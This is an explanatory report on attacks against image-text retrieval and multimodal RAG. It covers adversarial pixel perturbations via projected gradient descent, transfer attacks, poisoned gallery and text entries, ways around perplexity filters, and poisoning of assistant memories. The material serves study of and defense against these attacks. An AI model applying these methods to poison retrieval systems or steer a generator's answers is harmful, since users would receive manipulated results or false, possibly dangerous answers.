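# Adversarial images and poisoned entries against image-text retrieval

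## How image-text retrieval works and where an attacker can act

Image-text retrieval is finding images that match a written query, or texts that match an image. Photo libraries, online shops and social platforms rely on it, as do question-answering systems that look up pictures before they reply. Modern systems use a neural network to turn each image and text into a vector, called an *embedding*, so that similar content gets nearby vectors. They then rank the stored items by how close their vectors are to the query's vector.

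The ranking depends only on the vectors. Anyone who can upload an image can change its pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, until its vector is close to those of unrelated queries. An image altered this way is an *adversarial image*. A *poisoned entry* is any item, with or without altered pixels, that an attacker adds to the searched collection to change results or answers.

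### Two encoders and one space

CLIP is the standard example of an *image-text encoder*, a model that maps images and texts into one shared embedding space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources and released the weights (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP contains two networks, an image encoder that turns pixels into a vector and a text encoder that does the same for words. Each ends in a linear projection, which gives the two vectors the same number of dimensions.

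The training is contrastive: the model learns by separating right pairs from wrong ones. Each step takes N images with their N captions, which makes N × N possible pairings, of which only N are real. Write uᵢ for the embedding of image i and vⱼ for the embedding of caption j, both scaled to length 1. The score of a pairing is sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ) / τ, where τ is a temperature that the training also adjusts. One half of the loss asks for the right caption given the image:

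Image loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

The other half of the loss is for picking the right image given the caption, and the total loss is the average of the two halves. Lowering it pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other N − 1 captions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared the correct pairs with roughly a billion wrong ones. They altered the images only by random square cropping. The training data therefore included no images whose pixels had been changed to move the embedding.

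### From a query to a ranked list

Suppose a user types "a red bicycle" into an image search built on CLIP. The operator has already run every image in the *gallery*, the collection that users search, through the image encoder and stored the vectors. The text encoder now computes a vector q for the query. The *retriever*, the component that does the ranking, compares q with each stored vector g by cosine similarity:

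cos(q, g) = (q · g) / (‖q‖ ‖g‖)

It sorts the gallery from the highest value to the lowest and returns the top k items.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but three are enough to show the weakness. Let the query be (1, 0, 0). All the vectors below have length 1 (up to rounding), so each one's cosine with the query is its first coordinate.

| Stored image | Embedding | Cosine with the query |
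|---|---|---|
| Red bicycle | (0.352, 0.936, 0) | 0.352 |
| Advertisement for a phone | (0.280, 0, 0.960) | 0.280 |
| Bowl of soup | (0, 0.600, 0.800) | 0 |

The bicycle ranks first. Turning the advertisement's vector about six degrees, to (0.385, 0, 0.923), raises its cosine with the query to 0.385 and moves the advertisement into first place, although the query and the other two images have not changed.

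The low cosines in the table are realistic. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured similarities in ImageBind, a Meta encoder that covers six kinds of input. The average was 0.311 between an image and its own caption, and 0.014 between a random image and the captions in general. Images sit closer to other images than to text, and texts closer to other texts, a separation known as the *modality gap*. This helps someone attacking a text-to-image search, because the crafted image only has to score higher than the correct image, which scores around 0.3.

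### Retrieval that feeds a generator

In *multimodal retrieval-augmented generation* (multimodal RAG), a model answers questions using retrieved images and texts, and the gallery is called the knowledge base. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built a typical pipeline in *MM-POISONRAG*. Given a written question, a CLIP-type retriever picks the N image-text pairs whose images lie closest to the question, with N = 5 in most of their runs. An optional reranker then asks a multimodal language model whether each pair is relevant and keeps the K pairs with the highest probability of "Yes". Finally, the generator, also a multimodal language model, writes the answer from those one or two pairs.

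Other systems take a picture as part of the question. In *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a user might submit a photograph of the White House and ask which building it shows. The query and the stored entries are both image-text pairs, and the retriever compares the query with the stored pairs. For an attack to work in either design, the retriever must return the poisoned entry, and the entry must then lead the generator to give the attacker's answer.

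The encoders available in 2026 have partly moved away from the design of CLIP, which is five years old. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) contrasts CLIP and its relative SigLIP, which have separate towers for images and text, with newer embedders built from multimodal language models. These newer embedders can take a photograph and its description as a single input and return one vector for both. The closed commercial models include Google's Gemini Embedding 2, Amazon's Nova MME and Voyage's Multimodal 3.5. Google announced Gemini Embedding 2 as a public preview in March (Choi and Duerig, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*) and made it generally available in April. Models with public weights include Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding, Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 and Tencent's WeMM-Embedding. *WeMM-Embedding* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent's model is deployed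 in WeChat's search, recommendation and e-commerce services.

Zhang et al. and Ha et al. ran their attacks mainly against CLIP and similar encoders. Their success rates may not carry over to newer embedders that process image and text together in one network.

### Three places to interfere

When a system searches by image, it computes a vector from the query photograph. An attacker can make a small change to that photograph so that the search returns the wrong items from the gallery. The attack leaves the stored items unchanged.

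An attacker can also add an item to the gallery. Zhang and colleagues point to social media and product listings as the obvious places to do this, because users fill those collections themselves. In Ha and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can likewise insert a few image-text pairs into the knowledge base but cannot alter or delete existing entries.

The third place an attacker can act is the encoder's training data. CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs came from public web sources, so someone who publishes the right pages could in principle plant pairs that teach the encoder a false association. A separate literature covers that problem. The rest of this report covers altered query images and added gallery items, both of which leave the trained encoder unchanged.

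### How much the attacker knows

An attacker with *white-box* access knows the weights of the attacked model, while one with *black-box* access does not. White-box access is more plausible for retrieval than for a language model behind an API, because many operators download a public encoder and run it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues add that attackers can extract models and that breaches can expose weights. Their attacker needs a sample of the kind of query that users send, but no knowledge of the other items in the gallery.

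WeMM-Embedding has public weights and is used in a very large commercial platform, so an attack on it is close to practical. An attacker would still have to guess that the production services run the released version.

An attacker without the model's weights can try a *transfer attack*, computing the image on a surrogate model and using it against the target. The attacker can also query the target repeatedly, keeping random changes that raise the similarity. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods with a single image meant to match captions in general. They added it to a gallery of 5,000 photographs from the MS COCO dataset, allowed each pixel value to change by at most 16/255, and tested 25,000 captions. The transferred image ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind and 76.2% on a vision-transformer version of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. It ranked first for only 0.2%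 on AudioCLIP and 0.1% on an OpenCLIP model with a convolutional image encoder. The query-based attack, with up to 100,000 queries, ranked first for at most 5% of captions on each of the four models.

The two high figures may be weak evidence of transfer between unrelated encoders, because ImageBind and the OpenCLIP transformer may share most of their weights. Before any attack, they ranked the right image first for 48.4% and 48.5% of captions, and their other scores were just as close, as one would expect if the weights were largely the same. Ha and colleagues report good transfer from CLIP to OpenCLIP and SigLIP, but their images already depicted something relevant before the pixels were optimised, so the perturbation may account for only part of the result.

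An attacker may be able to use an open model as a surrogate for a related closed one. For most of EmbeddingGemma 2's training, Schechter Vera and colleagues taught it to reproduce the vectors of Gemini Embedding 2, a closed model. They dropped that objective in the final stage so that the smaller model could develop its own embedding space. Experiments would be needed to determine how similar the two spaces remain and whether that is enough for a transfer attack.

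Studies use different terms for the attacker's access. Liu and colleagues use "full access" to mean that the attacker knows everything about the retriever and nothing about the generator. Ha and colleagues list access to the retriever, reranker and generator separately, which is less likely to cause confusion.

### Changing pixels within a budget

A real attacker uploads pixels, and the operator's encoder computes the vector, so the attacker can't move the vector directly as in the toy example. But the encoder is differentiable, so anyone with its weights can calculate how a small change in each pixel value would affect the cosine.

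Let x be the original image, δ the change, f the image encoder and z the embedding that the attacker wants to approach. That target may be the vector of one query or of another image. It may also be the average of many queries, which is the way to a *hub*, an item that is among the nearest neighbours of many unrelated queries. The attacker solves

maximise cos( f(x + δ), z ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the *perturbation budget*, which researchers write as a fraction of the 0 to 255 range. With a budget of 8/255, each red, green and blue value can change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A budget of 16/255 doubles that limit.

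The usual method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Starting from x₀ = x, it repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α ∇L(xₜ) )

Here L is the cosine above, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The attacker wants a higher cosine, so each step follows the gradient upward, which is equivalent to descending on the negative cosine. The projection Π clips each value back into the budget. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 must stay between 112 and 128, so if a step would carry it to 131, the projection sets it to 128. Values must also stay between 0 and 255. A common variant uses only the sign of the gradient, so all pixel values move by the same amount per step. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 steps for each image.

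*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the standard reference for PGD, uses the same procedure defensively, replacing training inputs with their perturbed versions to make a classifier more robust. A transfer attack uses the same formula but takes the gradient from the surrogate.

### Counting successes

Researchers measure retrieval quality by recall in the top k results (R@k), the share of a query's relevant items that appear in the top k, averaged over all queries. For an attacker's item, R@k can also mean the share of queries that return that item in the top k.

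Recall can be high for both the attacker's image and the correct images. In Zhang and colleagues' white-box test on ImageBind, with the same gallery and budget as above, the attacker's image reached an R@10 of 99.0%, yet R@10 for the correct images fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the attacker's image takes up only one of the ten places. An operator who monitored only R@10 for the correct images would hardly have noticed the attack. At k = 1 there is no room for both, and R@1 for the correct images dropped from 48.4% to 10.9%.

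RAG experiments need two further numbers. The *retrieval success rate* (ASR-R) records how often poisoned entries come up in retrieval. The *generation success rate* (ASR-G) records how often the model gives the attacker's answer. For M target questions Qᵢ with attacker's answers Aᵢ, it is

ASR-G = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ answer to Qᵢ = Aᵢ ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. This is also the quantity that the attacker of Liu and colleagues sets out to maximise. ASR-G can lag well behind ASR-R, for instance when the generator reads a genuine entry next to the poisoned one and follows the genuine one.

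Neither rate has a single agreed definition. For generated answers, Ha and colleagues require an exact match on one benchmark and an overlap of key entities on another. For retrieval, they count the poisoned entries that reach the generator after any reranking and divide by the number injected. With one injected entry per question, this rate equals the share of questions for which the poisoned entry reaches the generator. With five per question and a generator that reads only one entry, the rate cannot exceed 20%, even if the entry it reads is poisoned every time.

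## Why small pixel changes are easier to hide than small text edits

A seller who wants an advertisement to appear under unrelated searches could alter its picture or its text. The picture is usually considered safer to alter because an image contains a very large number of values, and the seller can change each one slightly without people noticing the result. The gradient gives a direction for every pixel at once, so the seller can choose tiny changes that add up to a large change in the embedding. Text consists of separate words, so a reader can see each replacement, and a gradient only helps the seller guess which replacements to try.

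The premises about pixels and gradients are well supported, but the premise about what people notice is weaker. An attacker can also poison a text collection without leaving anything that looks odd to a reader.

### How tiny changes add up

Many CLIP-type encoders take an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values at three colours per pixel. A budget of 8/255 allows 17 levels for each value, so the number of different images within the budget is about 185,000 digits long.

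Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why the number of values matters. Suppose a model gives an image x the score w · x, where w holds one weight per pixel value. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε should raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, all by the full ε. Every change then pushes the score the same way:

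shift = ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε m n

Here n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays the same however large the image is, but the shift grows with n.

Suppose the weights are random and scaled so that w has length 1. With n = 150,528, the average weight has a size of about 0.00206, and a coordinated change of 8/255 to every value shifts the score by about 9.7. If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is only 0.031. The coordinated change moves the score about 310 times as far, although both changes are equally large at every pixel.

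With random weights, that ratio is √(2n/π), which is about 22 for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. If all the weights had the same size, the ratio would reach its maximum of √n, or 388 for the larger image. Coordination would gain nothing if the score depended on a single pixel value.

Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with small images of handwritten digits also suggest that the coordination of pixel changes matters more than their size. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of images that they had altered along the gradient. Training the network on images with two kinds of random noise barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. Training it on images altered along the gradient lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

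Real image encoders are not linear, and later work has challenged the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that even linear models are not always vulnerable. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small perturbation can flip a linear classifier's decision if the image's score is small compared with the length of w, so vulnerability depends on both the model and the image.

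The factor of 310 is therefore an illustration, not a prediction for CLIP. But the attack works without linearity as long as a small step along the gradient raises the similarity, because projected gradient descent computes a new gradient after every step.

In practice, an attacker needs to change an image only slightly. Zhang and colleagues repeated their white-box test on ImageBind with four budgets. At 8/255, the attacker's image ranked first for 62.8% of captions. The share rose to 85.1% at 16/255 and 90.5% at 32/255, and doubling the budget again to 64/255 added only one percentage point.

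### Replacing words one at a time

If a text has 20 words, each with ten acceptable synonyms, an attacker can replace one word in 200 ways and two words in 19,000 ways. A computer can try them all, but with so few candidates, none is likely to land close to an unrelated query. Replacing any number of words gives about 7 × 10²⁰ texts, but most of those are no longer small edits.

Researchers who attack text retrieval usually write new passages instead of editing old ones. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, start from a random passage in the collection and replace its tokens, the words and word pieces that a text encoder reads. The encoder looks up a vector e for each token, and the gradient with respect to that vector shows which direction would raise the similarity to the target queries. The attacker can't move the vector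 a little in that direction, because only the vectors of real tokens are available. So the method, called HotFlip, gives each possible replacement t′ for a token t an estimated value:

estimated value of t′ = e(t′) · ∇ sim

where ∇ sim is the gradient of the similarity with respect to e(t). Zhong and colleagues pick a position at random, take the 100 replacements with the highest estimates, run each through the encoder and keep the best. They repeat this 5,000 times for a passage of 50 tokens.

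Each of those steps changes at most one token, while a single step of projected gradient descent can change all 150,528 pixel values. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, a Google model that reads images through a SigLIP encoder. The attack altered a picture of a red traffic light, and by the eighth step the model scored "go" above "stop". This test used a single picture, so it doesn't show how often the attack works.

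Tokens pose another difficulty because the attacker uploads text, which the system splits into tokens again, not always in the same way. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, found that this mismatch was the main reason Zhong and colleagues' method sometimes did worse than simply adding the query to the passage. By comparison, rounding a pixel to a whole level moves it by at most half a level.

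Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, discards any candidate that would split differently. It also averages the gradient over 50 slightly different versions of the text and replaces tokens at up to 20 positions per round. With 128 candidates per position, it can try about 2,560 texts in each of 100 rounds.

Both methods produce strange text. One of Zhong and colleagues' passages, made for a group of questions about basketball, contains "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk parades". A passage that also has to carry a readable message is harder to make. When they required the passage to open with a conspiracy slogan, the share of queries that returned a single poisoned passage in the top 20 fell from 84.2% to 11.7%. An altered advertisement still shows the product, so the image attacker doesn't have to set aside any pixels for the message.

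### How many passages it takes

All the results below come from white-box attacks. Contriever and DPR are text encoders from Meta. The web passages come from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, and the Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions.

| Study | Encoder | Items added | Collection | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageBind (2023) | 1 image, 16/255 | 5,000 photographs | Image captions | 85.1%, top 1 |
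| Zhong and colleagues | Contriever (2022) | 1 passage | 2.7 million Wikipedia passages | General questions | 84.2%, top 20 |
| Zhong and colleagues | DPR (2020) | 50 passages | The same | The same | 18.8%, top 20 |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Nine text encoders | 10 passages | 8.8 million web passages | One concept, such as Harry Potter | Over 50% on six encoders, top 10 |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | The same | 100 passages | The same | Web searches of all kinds | 5% to 20% on most encoders, top 10 |

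Contriever is an unusual case because it compares embeddings by their dot product, which grows with vector length, so a passage with a very long vector can score highly for almost any query. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length, their attack's success rate dropped from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. CLIP-type systems use cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the other text encoders make a fairer comparison. With 500 passages, the attack got a passage retrieved for at least half of the Wikipedia questions on every single-vector encoder Zhong and colleagues tried. Newer models are also vulnerable. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that Qwen3-Embedding, built on a language model and released in 2025, was about as vulnerable as the average of the nine models they tested.

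For queries of all kinds, a single GASLITE passage never reached the top ten, while a single image ranked first for most captions. This difference is not due to pixels alone. The image competed with 5,000 photographs and the passage with 8.8 million texts, and captions of everyday photographs are more alike than web searches. The modality gap also helped the image. Zhang and colleagues removed that advantage by using photographs instead of captions as queries, and their image ranked first for only 5.5% of queries on ImageBind, even though the gallery held just 200 bird photographs.

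No experiment here tests both image and text attacks on the same collection with the same queries. The figures show that a text attacker needs more poisoned entries as the target queries become more varied.

### Catching unnatural text

An operator can check passages automatically with *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a passage of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

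where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Ordinary prose scores low and a string of unrelated words scores high. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Zhong and colleagues could separate ten of their poisoned passages from Wikipedia passages almost perfectly.

The attacker in that test made no effort to avoid the filter. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried adapting their attack to a filter that rejected any passage more surprising than the most surprising genuine one. The filter caught ordinary GASLITE passages, but three variants kept most of their success. One added GPT-2's perplexity to the objective, one cut the optimised text from 100 tokens to 10, and one considered only tokens to which GPT-2 assigned a high probability. The tests covered only one encoder, Microsoft's E5, which was easier to attack than some of the others.

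*Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) suggests mixing the optimised tokens with natural text. This would lower the average score over the whole passage, which may be enough to get past a simple filter. An operator could respond by scoring short stretches separately.

Zhang and colleagues argue that altered images are harder to detect because they contain no odd phrasing and cause no rise in perplexity. This is true, but it only rules out a detector made for text. An operator could still look for traces of the attack in the pixels or the embedding.

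### What people notice in an altered image

Many papers assume that a small perturbation budget makes a change invisible. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu et al., 2019) looked at 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, the family of measures this budget belongs to. Half of those 27 used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

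Sen and colleagues then tested the assumption. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and gradually increased a perturbation until they could just see a difference. The analysis covers the 42 people who passed the attention checks. On the cat, the median participant noticed a change to a small rectangle at 35 levels, but a change to a larger square at only 12. Location also mattered, since the same number of altered red values went unnoticed up to 62 levels when scattered at random, but only up to 37 around the cat's eyes. No single limit on pixel values can fit all of these results.

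The results for adversarial perturbations are less favorable to attackers. On the panda, the median participant noticed a one-step gradient perturbation at a total change of about 4 levels per value. On the macaw, people noticed a projected gradient descent perturbation at a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels. The common budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 allow considerably larger changes, so many of the images in attack papers would probably look different beside the originals.

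But the participants had seen the original, could go back to it, and were looking for a change. A shopper or moderator sees only the uploaded picture and has no reason to suspect that faint grain is deliberate. The attacker needs the picture to look ordinary, which is easier than making it look identical to the original. At budgets of 32/255 or 64/255, the grain may be obvious even without the original, but Zhang and colleagues had little extra success at those levels.

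A pixel norm can also overstate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which changes many pixel values by a large amount but is hardly visible. An attacker who ignores the limit on the pixel norm may therefore find less visible changes than one who stays within it.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the pixel budget with LPIPS, a distance between the activations that two images produce in a neural network. They asked crowdworkers to judge seven types of perturbation, and LPIPS agreed well with the answers. Their attack, limited by LPIPS, cut the accuracy of the most robust image classifier they studied to 2.4%.

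Sen and colleagues had found that distances based on neural networks do not match human perception either. Of the measures they tried, the 3-norm, another pixel norm, fit best. The two results can both be right, since a measure may rank perturbations by visibility roughly correctly even if no single value marks the point where people notice them. Until retrieval studies test their images on viewers, "imperceptible" in their papers is best read as "within the stated budget".

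### Text that looks normal

Some poisoned text doesn't need to be hidden. A language model can write a fluent false answer to a question, and the retriever may rank it highly because it is about the question. An attacker who knows the exact query can instead add it to an unrelated message. When Ben-Tov and Sharif did this, the combined text reached the top ten for between 31% and 96% of queries, depending on the encoder.

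Relevant text doesn't always rank highly, however. In another of their tests, the attacker tried to promote an invented phone brand among 8.8 million passages, including many about real phones. Ten copies of a readable advertisement never reached the top ten, but ten copies with optimised endings did so for 76.2% of phone queries the attacker had not seen. The plain advertisement was written as a joke, not to rank well, so a more carefully written one might have done better.

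Web pages also let an attacker hide text from readers. White letters on a white background, or words in a comment in the page's code, may be invisible on screen but still reach the encoder if the system reads the code directly. The attacker can then use gibberish. An operator can prevent much of this by indexing only what a browser would display.

Single-character edits are another exception. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a", but the encoder may split the altered word into completely different tokens, which can move the embedding a long way. Character edits can mislead CLIP's text encoder too. But a short text has room for only a few, so they are probably better at pushing the text away from its proper queries than at bringing it close to a chosen one.

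An attacker who knows the encoder's weights can alter an advertisement's image to move its embedding towards unrelated queries, while the image still looks like an ordinary advertisement to anyone who doesn't compare it with the original. Doing the same with visible text usually means adding words that look out of place, or at least words about the other topic. Text may be just as easy to disguise if the attacker is willing to write about that topic or can hide words in the page's code. In multimodal RAG systems that rank entries by their images alone, changing an entry's text doesn't affect its rank, so the attacker has to change the image.

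## Making one image match one chosen target

The simplest pixel attack alters an image to match a single target, which can be a text, another image or a sound. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) calls the result an adversarial illusion. A person still sees the original picture, but the encoder gives it an embedding close to the target's. For example, a seller could alter a photograph of a phone to match the query "red bicycle".

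As before, the attacker maximises cos( f(x + δ), z ) within the budget ε. Here z = h(y) is the embedding of the target y, and h is the encoder for the target's modality. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but doesn't have to know which application will use the embedding.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested this attack on ImageBind and on AudioCLIP, which extends CLIP to sound. They took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, gave each a randomly chosen label as its target, and ran the attack for 7,500 steps on each. An attack succeeded if the image ended up closer to its target than to any other label.

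| Image | ImageBind: success | ImageBind: mean cosine with target | AudioCLIP: success | AudioCLIP: mean cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| Altered, 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| Altered, 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| Altered, 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |
| Genuine photograph of the target | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |

Changing each pixel value by one level was nearly always enough. The altered images matched their targets much more closely than genuine photographs did.

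The error carries over to applications that use the embedding. When a diffusion model generated images from the embeddings of images altered at 16/255, a separate classifier gave 64% of the generated images the attacker's label. Images generated from the embeddings of unaltered images got their correct label only 42% of the time.

### Matching a label and winning a search

In that experiment, the image was the query and the labels were ranked by their similarity to it. In a text-to-image search, the text is the query, so the attacker's image has to score higher than every other image in the gallery. The white-box images would do so easily, with a cosine of 0.96 against about 0.29 for a genuine photograph, but the black-box results are less convincing.

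Zhang, Jha and colleagues also ran a query-based attack on ImageBind, with a budget of 16/255. They reached the target label for 98% of images after about 19,000 queries per image. But they stopped each run once the label had changed, and the average cosine similarity was only 0.26. In an image search, many of these images would probably rank below a real photograph of the target. Letting the runs continue to 100,000 queries raised the average to 0.37.

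The same problem affects their attack on Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder whose weights are secret. They computed initial perturbations on open models, then refined them with about 18,000 queries to Titan per image, which cost roughly a dollar per image at the time. Titan then assigned the target label to 42% of the 50 images. The average cosine similarity with the target was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for genuine pairs, so the success rate in a search could be well below 42%.

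### Targeted and untargeted attacks

All of these attacks are *targeted*, because the attacker chooses where the embedding should go. An *untargeted* attack only moves the embedding away from its proper matches, which is usually easier because many directions work. Either kind can alter a stored image or a query image.

| | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Stored image altered | A phone advertisement appears under "red bicycle" | A banned photograph stops appearing under accurate queries |
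| Query image altered | A search by photograph returns the attacker's product | A search by photograph returns irrelevant items |

The best-known early attacks on image-text matching were untargeted and altered both the image and its caption. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, noticed that changes computed separately can work against each other, for instance by moving both embeddings in the same direction. Their method, Co-Attack, coordinates the changes. For CLIP-type models, it pushes the altered image's embedding away from the altered caption's.

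Before introducing Co-Attack, its paper compared altering the image with altering the caption on ALBEF, a 2021 model that adds a third network to combine image and text. The attacks could change the image by up to 2/255 and replace one token in the caption. The test used 1,000 photographs from the Flickr30K dataset and counted how often an attack made the top-ranked caption for an image wrong. Altering the caption alone succeeded 7.3% of the time, altering the image alone 59.2%, and altering both 66.4%, so most of the effect came from the image.

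Co-Attack often failed on models other than the one used to compute it. In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) traced many of these failures to images having several good captions. Co-Attack pushes an image away from one caption, but the second model may still place it near another. For this reason, 50.5% of the images that worked on ALBEF failed on TCL, a model with the same architecture.

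Their own method, SGA, first alters all the captions tᵢ of an image to get tᵢ′. It then looks for the image change that solves

minimise Σᵢ Σₛ cos( f( resize(x + δ, s) ), h(tᵢ′) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where s runs over several image sizes. Finally, it alters the caption again to push it away from the finished image. Other captions now spoiled the transfer for 28.9% of images instead of 50.5%. Overall, SGA improved on the best earlier success rates from ALBEF to TCL by between 9.8 and 30.2 percentage points.

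Neither method is much direct help to someone uploading an advertisement. The uploader can't edit other people's queries, and wants the image to appear for a particular query, not just to stop appearing for the queries it matches.

### Why a perturbation works on a second encoder

Two encoders have separate embedding spaces, so a vector from one means nothing in the other. A transfer attack works if the altered image moves closer to "red bicycle" in both spaces. Suppose the attacker takes one step using the sign of the surrogate's gradient a, and let b be the gradient of the encoder under attack. For a small step,

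gain on the attacked encoder ≈ ε Σᵢ sign(aᵢ) bᵢ

If the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel value, the attacker gains as much as with white-box access. If the signs agree at a share p of the values, and agreement doesn't depend on the gradient's size, the attacker gets about (2p − 1) times the white-box gain. That is zero at 50% agreement and 2% of the white-box gain at 51%.

Even 2% can matter because an image has so many values. In the linear example from the previous section, a fully coordinated change shifted the score by 9.7. 2% of that is 0.19, about six times the typical effect of random noise. That may be enough to disturb a ranking slightly, but bringing the image close to a chosen target takes much better agreement over hundreds of steps.

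Encoders with similar architectures tend to respond more similarly to the same image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, while a convolutional network such as ResNet slides small filters across it, so the two are sensitive to different fine patterns. Training data also matters because it determines which patterns an encoder links to which words. If one encoder was initialized with the other's weights, the two share an architecture and start with the same learned links between patterns and words.

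Zhang, Jha and colleagues measured transfer at 16/255 with two versions of OpenCLIP as surrogates:

| Surrogate | Success on ImageBind | Success on AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 100% | 1% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0% | 88% |
| Both together | 100% | 90% |

ImageBind builds on a transformer version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP builds on a ResNet-50 version. The high figures therefore reflect transfer between related models, which supports the earlier suspicion that ImageBind and the OpenCLIP transformer share weights. A single image made to match captions in general showed the same transfer pattern.

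The apparent success of using both surrogates together may not generalize, because each attacked encoder was related to one of them. On Titan, a harder test, only 3% of the perturbations worked before the attackers began to query it.

The AudioCLIP figures also come from a partly trained checkpoint that was still close to CLIP. The perturbations did not transfer to the finished model, which had the same architecture. Further training on sound and images was apparently enough to prevent transfer, so an operator who fine-tunes a public encoder may get some protection from attackers who only have the public version.

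### Altering the user's photograph

*HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested two transfer methods from 2025 on multimodal RAG as baselines for its own white-box attack. AnyAttack uses a trained network to generate noise meant to make any image resemble any other. X-Transfer applies one precomputed noise pattern to every image. The white-box attack uses the retriever's weights and alters only the photograph in the user's query.

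HV-Attack first finds the image in the database that is least similar to the user's photograph. For 50 steps, it moves the query's embedding away from a caption of the user's photograph and towards a caption of that dissimilar image. For another 50 steps, it moves the embedding away from the user's question and towards a text passage that goes with the dissimilar image. Although the method moves the embedding towards a specific target, Luo and colleagues count any loss of useful results as success, so their figures are for an untargeted attack.

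The table gives R@5, here the share of questions for which at least one of the top five entries contains a correct answer. All the attacks had a budget of 8/255. OK-VQA and InfoSeek are sets of questions about photographs.

| Retriever and questions | Knowledge base | No attack | AnyAttack | X-Transfer | HV-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 5,046 from OK-VQA | 169,306 text passages | 50.6% | 50.1% | 48.1% | 14.0% |
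| The same model, fine-tuned | The same | 74.6% | 74.2% | 72.7% | 31.8% |
| CLIP ViT-H, 1,000 from InfoSeek | 2 million image-text pairs | 43.3% | 32.7% | 13.5% | 2.3% |

The transfer methods barely affected retrieval on OK-VQA, but X-Transfer cut recall on InfoSeek by more than two thirds. The two tests use different encoders and different knowledge bases, so the effects of these two factors can't be separated. In this system, the query's embedding is the sum of an image embedding and a text embedding. The InfoSeek entries contain images while the OK-VQA entries are text only, so the query's photograph probably has more influence on InfoSeek.

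Fine-tuning helped even against white-box attacks. A simpler attack, which only pushes the photograph away from its own caption, reduced R@5 on the original CLIP ViT-L/14 to 12.8%, slightly lower than HV-Attack did. On the fine-tuned version, the same attack left R@5 at 56.9%.

The effect on answers is harder to interpret, because Luo and colleagues gave the generator a different altered photograph from the one they gave the retriever. A user submits only one photograph, so an attacker would need control inside the system to supply both. The generator's copy also carried X-Transfer noise. On InfoSeek with CLIP ViT-H, BLIP-2, a 2023 model, gave exactly correct answers to 20.4% of questions before the attack. X-Transfer alone lowered that to 5.1%, and the full attack lowered it to 3.3%. LLaVA's score on OK-VQA fell less, from 63.3 to 54.2.

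### Altering images that an agent remembers

Some AI assistants store earlier conversations, including pictures, and retrieve them when a related question comes up. Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, attack this memory with a method called Lucid. They consider an attacker who alters a user's pictures through a compromised image host or a malicious app component. If the model interprets an altered picture of a meal containing an allergen as a bowl of fruit, the assistant might later call the meal safe.

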